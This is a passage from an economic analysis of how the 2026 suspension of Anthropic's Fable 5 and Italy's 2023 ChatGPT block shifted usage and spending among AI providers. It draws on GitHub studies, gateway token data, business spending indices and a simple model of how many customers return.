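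Several companies released models in the same weeks, which makes the effect of the suspension hard to isolate.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order; Anthropic switches off both models |
| 16 June | Developers get access to Zhipu's GLM-5.2 |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
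| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls; Anthropic releases Sonnet 5, a cheaper model |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone |
| 16 July | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 |
| 20 July | Anthropic adds Fable 5 to its more expensive subscriptions |
| 24 July | Anthropic releases Opus 5 |

### Programmers who used Claude

Only Hua's study followed individual users through the suspension. It used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. Programmers propose changes to a project there by opening a pull request, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a line to the request crediting the model that helped. Hua found 297 developers who had credited Fable 5 during its three days on sale and tracked them until mid-July.

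Before the suspension, 82.3% of these developers' pull requests that credited Claude listed Fable 5 as the model. During the suspension, 0.9% listed Fable 5 and 74.6% listed Opus 4.8. In the two weeks after Fable 5 returned, its share recovered only to 26.9%.

One developer's customised credit line distorts the last figure. In July, a third of the group's Claude-credited requests didn't name a model, and 82% of that third came from this developer. Without those requests, Fable 5's share after its return would be about 37%, still less than half its June share.

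These percentages match the prediction that users fall back on the same firm's older model, but the sample contains only work that credits Claude, so it could hardly have shown anything else. Suppose a developer opens ten pull requests a week, all with Fable 5. During the suspension, the developer opens six with Opus 4.8 and four with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The four Codex requests carry no Claude credit and drop out of the sample, so Opus 4.8 appears to have taken all of the work when it took 60%.

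Hua also collected every pull request these developers opened, whether or not it credited Claude. They opened 4.8 per person per day in the two weeks before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after the model returned, so they evidently didn't stop work to wait for it. The share crediting Claude fell from 16.5% in the three launch days to 6.7% during the suspension, then rose to 8.1% after the return. Of the 253 developers active during the suspension, only 84 credited Claude at all.

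That drop probably doesn't reflect a large move away from Anthropic, because the share had also been 6.7% before Fable 5 came out. The share was unusually high during the three launch days, when the group opened 9,202 pull requests, about ten per person per day, or twice the usual rate. Hua's selection explains some of this, since a developer had to open at least one pull request with Fable 5 in those days to enter the group. People trying a new model may also be more inclined to mention it.

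A missing credit is weak evidence of which tool a developer used. Hua checked 1,219 merged pull requests whose underlying code credited a Claude model, and only 1.0% also named the model in the description, where the study looked for credits. The 93% of pull requests without a Claude credit during the suspension could therefore be the work of Claude, a competitor's model or an unaided human. In Hua's data, developers who continued to credit Claude moved down to Opus 4.8 almost at once, but the data can't show how many developers also gave work to OpenAI.

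The study is more informative about how much users needed to leave. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. Hua tested whether this gap mattered in practice with a difference-in-differences comparison of the share of pull requests merged within a week. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never credited Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), which is compatible with a slight loss, no effect or a modest gain.

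The merge rate is not a sensitive measure, because these developers already got more than 90% of their requests merged, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 requests, the developers merged 95% themselves, so a merge mostly shows that the developer was satisfied. One of Hua's alternative calculations, which counted all pull requests and gave each developer equal weight, found a significant gain of 3.6 points (0.1 to 7.1). The typical user may therefore have missed Fable 5 a little more than the busiest users did. Even so, a programmer who can get nearly the same work accepted with Opus 4.8 has little reason to set up a new tool for a few weeks.

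### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's data cover many companies' models, so they could in principle show moves that Hua's sample misses. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an online article, grouped OpenRouter's 446 models by developer and added up the prompt tokens (the text customers sent in) that each developer's models received. Anthropic had 19.1% of these tokens in the week before Fable 5's release and 20.7% in the release week. Its share then fell to 17.7% and 17.6%. The share of GLM, Zhipu's family of models, rose from a reported zero to 6.7%, and the article concluded that GLM had taken most of the share Anthropic lost.

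The platform itself was growing quickly, however. Multiplying the shares by the weekly totals gives the actual volumes, in trillions of tokens:

| Week | All developers | Anthropic's share | Anthropic | GLM-5.2 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 9–15 June | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 16–22 June | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 23–29 June | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

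Anthropic's volume fell by about 6% from the release week to the end of June, but it was still more than a fifth higher than before Fable 5's release. The article puts Anthropic's loss of share at 3.1 percentage points, measured from the release week. That week is a poor baseline because it includes both the burst of interest in a new model and the first three days of the suspension. Compared with the week before the release, Anthropic lost 1.5 points.

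Even 1.5 points may be too high, because the article's table is faulty. The shares of the eight developers it lists add up to 99.8% and 99.9% in the first two weeks but 96.9% and 95.2% in the last two. Eight developers are unlikely to have had almost all the traffic on a platform with 446 models. The table's zero for GLM is also wrong. The same article puts the older GLM-5.1 at about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, which is 1.8% of that week's total, but the other seven developers' shares leave only 0.2% for everyone else. The GLM row matches the daily figures only if it counts GLM-5.2 alone.

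The weeks are more comparable when each developer's figure is expressed as a share of the total for the eight listed developers. Anthropic's share was 19.1% in the week before the release, then 20.7%, 18.3% and 18.5%, a overall loss of 0.6 points. GLM's share, counting the older model as well, rose from about 1.8% to 7.2% of the total, which is a large gain but smaller than the article claims.

Most of that gain can't simply be Anthropic's loss. Anthropic's weekly volume fell by 0.4 trillion tokens after the release week, while GLM-5.2 went from nothing to 2.1 trillion. Some customers may have left Anthropic while others arrived, which net figures would hide. But other Chinese developers look like a larger source. In the last week of June DeepSeek's volume fell by about 1 trillion tokens and GLM-5.2's rose by about 0.6 trillion, on a platform whose total barely changed. The five Chinese developers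 in the table together had 66.8% of tokens in the first week of June and 65.8% in the last. (As a share of the eight listed developers, this becomes a rise of about two points.)

Open-weight models had a high share of usage before Fable 5 came out. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, calculated on 2 June that they had 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens among the models it named. The web-hosting company Vercel runs a similar gateway, used mainly by live applications. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that four companies that make open-weight models went from 11% of its tokens in April to 29% in June. Most of the growth came from DeepSeek, whose models cost a small fraction of what Anthropic charges. This trend started in the spring, but someone who looked only at June could easily attribute it to the suspension.

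The daily figures also suggest that GLM-5.2's launch mattered more than Fable 5's absence. If programmers had turned to GLM as soon as they lost Fable 5, GLM-5.1's traffic should have risen over the following weekend. Instead, it handled 42 billion tokens on Saturday 13 June, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday, all below its usual 63 billion. Its traffic jumped to 231 billion only on Tuesday, when developers got access to GLM-5.2, and fell sharply by Friday as usage moved to the new model. *Quantitative Analysis* could not determine whether programmers or their automatic routing tools had caused the jump.

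The suspension may still have helped GLM-5.2. Programmers who had just lost a model might have been more willing to try a new one, and GLM-5.2 cost roughly a fifth as much as Opus 4.8. On Vercel's gateway, its number of customers grew far faster than its token volume, which is consistent with many teams trying it on small jobs. But Zhipu would presumably have launched the model anyway, and no one knows how many of those teams would have tried it if Fable 5 had still been available.

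OpenAI's gain on OpenRouter has attracted less attention, although its volume rose from 0.8 to 1.4 trillion tokens between the release week and the end of June. Token counts may understate how much work this represents. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens on a comparable task, Opus 4.8 about 41,000 and GPT-5.5 only 16,000. If OpenRouter's customers used similar numbers of tokens per task, moving a task from Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.5 would reduce Anthropic's volume by 41,000 tokens and increase OpenAI's by 16,000. OpenAI's extra 0.6 trillion tokens would then represent about as much work as 1.6 trillion GLM tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic's nearest rival, might therefore have gained almost as much work as GLM did, though some of that growth may have been unrelated to Fable 5.

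OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) explains that the platform's token totals also leave out requests that customers keep private. Token totals can differ widely from counts of paying customers. In OpenRouter's ranking with data to mid-September, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna was first and no Anthropic model was in the top ten, although Anthropic led Ramp's count of paying businesses in August.

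### Business customers and spending

Ramp's index, which covers more than 70,000 American businesses, shows no loss of customers at Anthropic during the suspension, and no gain at OpenAI.

| Month (2026) | Businesses paying Anthropic | Change in points | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0% | +2.5 | 39.5% |
| June | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8% | +0.3 | 39.8% |

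The May figures are from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), which introduced a new method, so they are not comparable with April's much lower figures. Anthropic's growth slowed in June and kept slowing in July and August, after Fable 5 had returned, so the suspension explains at most part of the slowdown.

The index would miss work that customers moved to OpenAI for three weeks while they kept paying Anthropic. Many could have done that, since Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found that 52% of businesses that used either company used both. The table is good evidence that the suspension didn't drive customers away for good, but weak evidence about where they sent their work in June.

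Ramp's data also shows no sudden move to open-weight models. The share of AI-buying businesses that used platforms hosting such models rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, about a quarter of a point a month. It kept rising at much the same pace, to 6.1% in July and 6.4% in August. In June, the median business using these platforms spent $248 per employee on AI, compared with $10.59 for the median AI-buying business. GLM-5.2 did succeed on OpenRouter, but in a part of the market that few American businesses use.

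Spending data better supports the view that OpenAI gained. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Anthropic was back at 65% in July. One would expect this pattern if some customers moved costly work to OpenAI during the suspension and later moved it back.

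Total spending on the gateway was rising too. For every $100 that customers spent there in May, they spent $127 in June. Anthropic's part rose from $65 to about $77 and OpenAI's from $13 to about $20. OpenAI grew faster, but Anthropic still added more dollars. Anthropic's share had also been about 61% in April, so its high point in May may have been the anomaly. (Vercel values all usage at list prices, so these amounts leave out any discounts.)

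Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* gives similar evidence from another issuer of business cards. Anthropic retook the lead in spending from OpenAI in July, so OpenAI had been ahead in June, though the comparison doesn't show when OpenAI took the lead. The Financial Times story *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026) attributes a dip in Anthropic's revenue growth in June largely to the order and says growth had since recovered.

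OpenAI had also been competing hard for programmers before 12 June. In May, Ramp asked whether the launch of GPT-5.5 and free offers on Codex would turn the market back in OpenAI's favour. Customers who moved to Codex in June may have been responding to those offers. Monthly spending data can't distinguish them from customers who switched because they had lost Fable 5.

### The restriction on GPT-5.6

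The government's limits on GPT-5.6 kept OpenAI from offering its best model to most customers until 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies were in the June preview. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected such severe limits. The wide release came in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

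The government's request kept GPT‑5.6 Sol off general sale for part of Fable 5's suspension, but how long depends on when OpenAI would otherwise have released it. If OpenAI would have released it on 26 June, the delay covered only the last five days of the suspension. If OpenAI had been ready earlier, the delay might have covered most of it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several weeks of testing and strengthening the model's safeguards, so a mid-June release may not have been possible even without the government's request.

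The request probably hurt OpenAI more after the suspension than during it. From 1 to 9 July, Fable 5 was back on sale while GPT-5.6 was not. A customer who had spent June looking for an alternative could return to Fable 5 during those eight days, before OpenAI had anything equally new to offer.

OpenAI's small measured gain is difficult to interpret. Customers could switch to GPT-5.5, but it was already available before Fable 5 was suspended, and Opus 4.8 was a close alternative that required no new account. Many more customers might have switched if OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 without restrictions on 13 June. OpenAI's gain is therefore a low estimate of what a rival can gain when it has a strong new model ready to sell.

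### Fable 5 after its return

Businesses were slow to adopt Fable 5 after it became available again. In July it accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (2026). (The breakdown Willison reproduced put its share of spending at 8.0%.) GPT-5.6 Sol, which became generally available on 9 July, accounted for 25% of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending on OpenAI's models. Businesses spent about three-quarters as much on Fable 5 as on Sol.

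Price is the most obvious reason. The law firm Steptoe (2026) lists Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for Sol. Ramp concluded that Fable 5's price had reached an upper limit on what businesses would pay for a better model. The stricter filter also made Fable 5 less attractive, since a customer who chose it for a coding task might get Opus 4.8 instead.

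Uncertainty about access may have mattered to subscribers as much as price. On 12 July, Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was winning users simply because nobody knew how long their subscriptions would include Fable 5. OpenAI had also just loosened the usage limits on its plans. Six days later, *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) reported that Anthropic would include the model in its Max and Team Premium plans from 20 July, at half the plans' usage limits. Willison thought that competition from Sol had forced the change and that Anthropic had originally wanted to limit Fable 5 because it lacked computing capacity. If so, some of the users OpenAI gained in July left because Anthropic was rationing the model, and they would have had the same reason to leave without any government order.

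Fable 5 recovered more strongly on Vercel's gateway, where its daily volume returned almost exactly to its level before the suspension. In July, it accounted for 13.2% of all spending on the gateway. That was about a fifth of the spending on Anthropic's models there, a much larger share than in Ramp's data. Developers who build applications on a gateway pay by the token, so the weekly limits on subscriptions didn't affect them.

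Nine in ten of the teams that used Fable 5 on Vercel's gateway in July had never used it before. Most of the original users may still have returned. For example, if 100 teams tried Fable 5 in June and 80 of them came back in July along with 720 new ones, nine in ten of July's 800 teams would be new. Fable 5 had been on sale for so few days in June that most of its eventual customers had not yet tried it.

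Vercel's spending data also give a rough idea of how much Fable 5 competed with Anthropic's other models. Anthropic's share of spending rose by about 4 points from June to July, while Fable 5 alone accounted for 13.2%. If nothing else had changed, about two-thirds of the spending on Fable 5 would otherwise have gone to other Claude models. The true proportion may be lower, because GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 also arrived in July and would have reduced Anthropic's share even without Fable 5. Still, the estimate fits Hua's finding that programmers moved easily between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

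Fable 5 also faced competition from Anthropic's own Opus 5, released on 24 July at a lower price. The Financial Times, citing Ramp's data, reported that Opus 5 had already overtaken Fable 5 in business spending.

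## What the Italian suspension of ChatGPT showed

OpenAI's block on ChatGPT covered only Italy, whereas the suspension of Fable 5 was worldwide. The Italian block lasted from 31 March to 28 April 2023, while people in France, Spain and Portugal kept using the chatbot. Economists have compared Italian programmers with programmers in neighbouring countries to estimate how much work the Italians lost. They have also looked for signs that people got round the block.

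### The order and OpenAI's response

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) recounts. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to the English announcement, partly reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), the authority objected that OpenAI gave people no information about the data it collected and appeared to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. ChatGPT also sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, or it could face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

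The order was about data, and OpenAI itself took ChatGPT offline in Italy, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023). OpenAI had little choice, because a chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user types.

Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April, set out the authority's terms for lifting the order. By 30 April OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, ask users in Italy their age, and let people correct or delete false statements about themselves. It also had to change its legal ground for training on users' data from its contract with them to either their consent or "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's rights. OpenAI had until 15 May to run an information campaign in the media and until 30 September to put a proper age-verification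 system in place.

For the first 12 days of the suspension, Italians did not know when ChatGPT would return. They had less reason to learn a different product during the remaining 16 days, because they could expect ChatGPT back by the end of the month if OpenAI cooperated.

OpenAI met the terms two days early. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists a longer privacy policy, a "welcome back" page linking to it, a way to have inaccurate information erased, and a form that let any European user keep their chats out of training. Users also had to confirm that they were over 13 and, if minors, had their parents' consent. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) notes that OpenAI last updated its privacy notice the day before the authority lifted the ban. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that some of the new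 information also went to users outside Europe.

None of these changes worsened ChatGPT's answers or raised its price. Italians who stayed away in May 2023 therefore had less reason to do so than customers who stayed away from Fable 5 in July 2026, who may have disliked its new terms. This makes Italy the better test of how much business a firm loses just from being unavailable.

### The fine and its annulment

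The authority kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. ABC News reported the fine in *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* when the authority announced it that December. The authority held that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach, had not shown a legal basis before training began, had informed users poorly, had no system for checking their ages, and had not carried out an earlier campaign due in May 2023.

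OpenAI challenged the decision, and the Court of Rome annulled it on jurisdictional grounds on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with its main base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority for cross-border data processing. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act alone. On 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Italian authority had begun formal proceedings, Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main base. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations completed before then. The court disagreed, because under European guidance a case moves to the new lead authority if the change comes before a final decision. Other countries' authorities had already sent their files to Ireland.

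The court ruled on the fine, not the 2023 suspension, and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no further appeal in its timeline of the case as of November 2026.

The ruling slightly supports the view that established firms gain from regulation. A developer that sells into Europe from abroad may have to deal with as many as 30 national authorities at once, as PPC Land points out, while one with an Irish subsidiary deals mainly with Ireland's. But most well-funded start-ups can set up a subsidiary, so the advantage is modest.

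### What Italians could use instead

The order did not affect GitHub Copilot, which used OpenAI's technology to suggest the next lines of code as a programmer typed. Italian programmers kept access to it, but it could replace only part of what ChatGPT did. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) notes that Copilot had no chat version until December 2023.

Sources disagree about whether Italians could use Claude or Bard during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote in 2024 that Italians could still use both products, which had launched a few weeks before the ban. Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's arrival in the European Union to 13 July 2023 and Claude's European launch to May 2024. The later dates are more convincing, because a launch in the United States did not make a product available in Italy. Italians could have reached Bard by connecting through another country, but they could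 have reached ChatGPT the same way.

Bonabi and colleagues conclude that Italians had no other general-purpose chatbot to switch to, but they leave out Bing. Microsoft had added a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to the search engine in February 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, also owns GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot. The two most obvious substitutes for ChatGPT therefore both came from OpenAI's partner and ran on OpenAI's technology. If users moved to them, Microsoft gained users, but no independent model developer did.

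### Three studies of programmers' work

All three studies use public activity on GitHub and the difference-in-differences method. They reach three different conclusions.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | About 8,200 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Italy compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
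| Period | Two working days before and after, then three more | Four working days before and after | Eight weeks before, the four-week ban, four weeks after |
| Main measure | Whether a developer published a release that day | Whether a developer produced anything that day; share of proposed changes accepted | Number of projects started, code updates and proposed changes per week |
| Overall result | Releases down about 50% for two days, only among developers with an employer or other organisation | No significant change, except fewer issues closed | Down 6.4% during the ban |
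| Less experienced developers | No consistent pattern | Quality up; output probably up | Down 15.2% |

The 50% figure comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). It appears in the abstract as a fall in output, but it is a fall in releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. Total activity and two broader measures of output did not change significantly. Developers who listed no organisation on their profile showed no effect on any of the four measures.

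A 50% fall in releases means about a dozen fewer people publishing on each of two days. The sample had 1,786 Italians, of whom 54%, or about 960, listed an organisation. On a typical day about 2.4% of such developers published a release, or roughly 23 of the Italians. Given the paper's standard error, the true fall could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Releases are also easy to postpone. A team that lost ChatGPT on Monday could publish on Thursday instead and lose almost nothing, and the difference had disappeared by Wednesday.

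In 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with one that split a much larger sample by account age, counting anyone who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced. In this group, the chance of producing something on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 23.4%. The share of proposed changes that project owners accepted rose by 1.2 points from an average of 2.6%, which is low because most people propose nothing on most days. Experienced developers' output did not change significantly, though they closed somewhat fewer issues (reported bugs and requests).

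Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the improvement after the loss of ChatGPT occurred because the tool had been misleading beginners. They cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions wrongly and readers missed the mistakes 39% of the time. They also say that ChatGPT may have been a distraction, and they have no data on how people used it that would show which explanation is right.

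The paper reports forty estimates, ten measures for each of four groups, and about two of those would look significant by chance alone. After correcting for this, Kreitmeir and Raschky still found strong evidence of better quality among the less experienced. The evidence of greater output became weak, with only one of three definitions of output coming close to significance. They found no similar rise in the working week before Easter in 2022, so the season is an unlikely explanation.

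Bonabi and colleagues followed developers for 16 weeks and matched each Italian with French and Portuguese developers who had similar histories. Italians' activity was 6.4% lower during the ban, with a plausible range of about 2% to 10%, and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Among the quarter of developers with the newest accounts, activity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. Developers with older accounts showed no significant change.

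The studies' different lengths can't fully explain their disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues already found 7.9% less activity in the first week of the ban, which includes the same four working days as the 2024 paper. The studies also measure activity differently. If a developer goes from ten code updates a day to eight, Bonabi and colleagues record a 20% fall, while a measure of whether the developer did anything that day shows no change. Yet Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they count actions instead. The remaining possible explanations are the choice of comparison countries and the definition of "less experienced", which includes people with six years on GitHub in one study and only the newest quarter of developers in the other. Beginners might have done worse while people with a few years' experience did better, but neither study tested this.

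Bonabi and colleagues' estimate deserves the most weight for the suspension as a whole, because they observed all four weeks and checked that the countries had moved together for eight weeks beforehand. However, the weekly losses were, in order, 7.9%, 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4%, and only the first is clearly distinguishable from zero. The fourth week included Italy's Liberation Day holiday on Tuesday 25 April. The researchers adjusted for the number of working days, but that would not account for people who also took the Monday off. They also found that Italians reviewed and discussed other people's code 9.6% more after the ban than before it. Regaining a tool they already had in March would not easily explain that increase, so something else may have differed between the countries in May.

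The 2024 paper's finding on quality is the most reliable result for the first few days. The 50% fall is the least reliable of the three results, and the researchers who reported it stopped presenting it as their main finding once they had more data.

None of the studies had data on which developers used ChatGPT, so each result is an average over users and non-users. If a third of Italian developers used it and the others were unaffected, a 6.4% average loss means users lost about 19%. A loss that large would be a good reason to look for a replacement. Hua found a much smaller loss among programmers who had to give up Fable 5, but they could move to Opus 4.8.

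### Getting round the block

The easiest way round a national block is a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a server in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated how much Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the ban, based on searches in the rest of the European Union. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, actual searches were 52 points higher than that estimate. The excess faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. Google scales these figures to the busiest day in the period, so they don't measure the share of Italians who searched for a VPN.

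They also looked at Tor, a free network that hides where a user is connecting from. Ordinary use barely changed, but use of Tor's "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder for websites to block, rose by about 9% over the week. This is better evidence of behaviour than searches are, since it counts people who connected. But it doesn't record which sites they visited, and far more people would have chosen a VPN. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use. The fading searches suggest that people found a VPN and stopped looking, although some may have given up.

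Many employers forbid VPNs on their devices, according to the 2024 paper. Getting around the restriction was therefore probably easier for a student at home than for a programmer at a bank, so the restricted firm would tend to keep its private users and lose its business users.

To show that VPNs had not distorted their results, Bonabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the first week of the ban, assuming few people had a VPN by then, and got similar figures. The Google data undermine that assumption, since interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day. If many Italians did keep using ChatGPT, the true effect of losing it was larger than 6.4%, and OpenAI lost fewer users than the block implies.

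### What happened to rivals' market shares

All three studies measure how much work programmers did, and none of them counts a rival's users. Programmers' output is only loosely connected to how many users a rival gains. Suppose that losing ChatGPT lowers a programmer's output by 10%, and that 64 of every 100 programmers go without any chatbot during the ban. Average output falls by 6.4% whether the other 36 all keep using ChatGPT through a VPN or all move to another chatbot that works equally well. OpenAI keeps those 36 users in the first case, and a rival gains them in the second.

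Bonabi and colleagues came closest to measuring diversion when they tested whether developers had switched to Copilot. Copilot fully supported only some programming languages, so if many people had switched, the ban should have reduced activity less in projects written in those languages. Activity fell by 5.2% in those projects and by 8.5% in the others. The researchers treat the two figures as similar and conclude that there was no substantial switching. But the gap suggests some switching, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable move to Copilot. The true difference could be anywhere from about 6 points in the opposite direction to 13 points in this one. The researchers also argue that volunteers who had been using a free chatbot were unlikely to start paying for Copilot for a month.

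Better evidence would compare Italy with France on weekly visits to Bing's chatbot, app downloads and new Copilot subscriptions before, during and after the ban. VPNs would still distort the visit counts, because an Italian who connects to ChatGPT through a server in Paris is counted as a French visitor, which lowers ChatGPT's Italian count and raises its French one. The GitHub studies avoid this problem because they use the location on each developer's profile.

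The proportional formula for diversion doesn't help either. Suppose ChatGPT had 90 of every 100 chatbot users in Italy and Bing had the other 10. The formula gives Bing a diversion ratio of 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 1, which means all 90 would move to Bing. The formula leaves out people who wait, use a VPN or go back to an ordinary search engine. Those were probably common choices in April 2023, because ChatGPT was only four months old and its users had recently managed without it.

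### A market with few substitutes

Bard and Claude were not yet available in Italy during the suspension, so we can't learn from it whether restricting the leading chatbot helps its nearest competitors. Even if few users switched, that would be weak evidence about June 2026, when customers had many more models to choose from and many businesses already paid two providers.

The cases also differ in what the restricted firm could still offer. Fable 5's users could switch to Opus 4.8, but OpenAI had to block every version of ChatGPT in Italy, so users there could keep using it only by getting around the block. This was possible only because the block was national, so the Italian evidence on circumvention doesn't apply to a global withdrawal like Fable 5's.

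If Italy blocked ChatGPT today, opening a free account with another chatbot would take less effort than setting up a VPN, so more people would probably switch and fewer would evade the block than in 2023. But some users would have stronger reasons to evade it now, because they have years of conversations in ChatGPT and have connected it to their other software. Businesses would find both options harder because they have rules on VPNs and need time to test a replacement.

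## Whether customers return once access is restored

A rival that gains users during a suspension has to keep them after it ends. The restricted firm is usually then selling the same product these users chose before. Many will go back unless something has changed in the meantime, such as the quality of the alternatives or how much of their work they have moved to the rival.

### What makes a shift last

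Customers who want to come back also face switching costs. Those who leave during a short suspension are mostly people who can switch easily, such as a programmer who only has to change one setting, and they can return just as easily.

Contracts can bring customers back or keep them away. A business that has paid the restricted firm for a year in advance will probably return to use what it bought. But if it signs a one-year contract with a rival during the suspension, it will be paying the rival long after access returns. Most consumers pay by the month, so contracts hardly bind them.

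Businesses that already use several providers can leave and return quickly. *Contested Ground* (2025), which includes a survey of organisations, suggests that they use several because earlier technologies left them dependent on one supplier. Consumers are less prepared to switch. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) reports that for most of that year fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another major provider. A consumer who loses access to a chatbot therefore often has to try an unfamiliar one or go without.

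Many users would go without a chatbot during a suspension. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) asked Americans how much money they would want for giving up AI chatbots for a month. The median answer was $11.40 and the mean was $124.50, so a minority would want far more than the rest. How often people used chatbots best predicted their answers. Light users can easily wait out a suspension, while heavy users, who are more likely to pay, have a strong reason to look for a replacement.

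A customer's chat history gives an advantage to whichever firm holds more of it. After a three-week suspension, a customer may have years of conversations with the restricted firm and only three weeks with the rival, but after a year's absence the rival has the more useful record. A rival can also connect its chatbot to services people use every day. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, gives the example of Google, which in 2026 began linking its Gemini chatbot to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. Someone who sets up those links during a suspension has a reason to keep using Gemini afterwards.

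Inattention can keep people paying for a service they no longer want. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) found that cancellations of all ten services it examined were much higher in months when a customer's bank card had to be replaced, which forced the customer to decide whether to renew. A suspension could prompt the same decision if the firm stops charging customers and later asks them to sign up again. If it keeps charging them, some will still be subscribers when the product returns because they never thought about cancelling. The rival also benefits from inattention, since some people who plan to subscribe for only a few weeks will forget to cancel.

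The rival also has to be good enough to keep customers once they can switch back. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that use of new models on OpenRouter rose quickly and then settled within weeks, so a suspension of a few weeks is long enough for many developers to try an alternative and judge it. But a lead in quality may not last. Demirer and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google and xAI (the maker of Grok) each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in a single year. The market can also change before the restricted product returns, as it did for Fable 5, which came back on less generous terms and soon had to compete with GPT-5.6.

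### How the final loss depends on returns and turnover

Suppose a firm has 100 customers and 20 leave during a suspension. If 12 of them return afterwards, the firm has 92 customers, 8 fewer than before the suspension.

Some of those 8 would have left within a year anyway. If half of the firm's customers normally stay for a year, 50 of the original 100 would have remained without the suspension. With the suspension, half of 92 remain, which is 46. A year later the firm is therefore only 4 customers worse off:

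customers who leave × share who don't return × share who would normally stay = 20 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4.

| Share of the 20 who return | Missing when access returns | Missing a year later if half normally stay | Missing a year later if 90% normally stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 8 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 14 | 7 | 12.6 |

High turnover makes the damage fade faster because the firm would soon have lost many of those customers anyway. The calculation assumes that the customers who left were as loyal as the rest, but they were probably less loyal. If only a quarter of the missing 8 would have stayed for the year, the final loss is 2.

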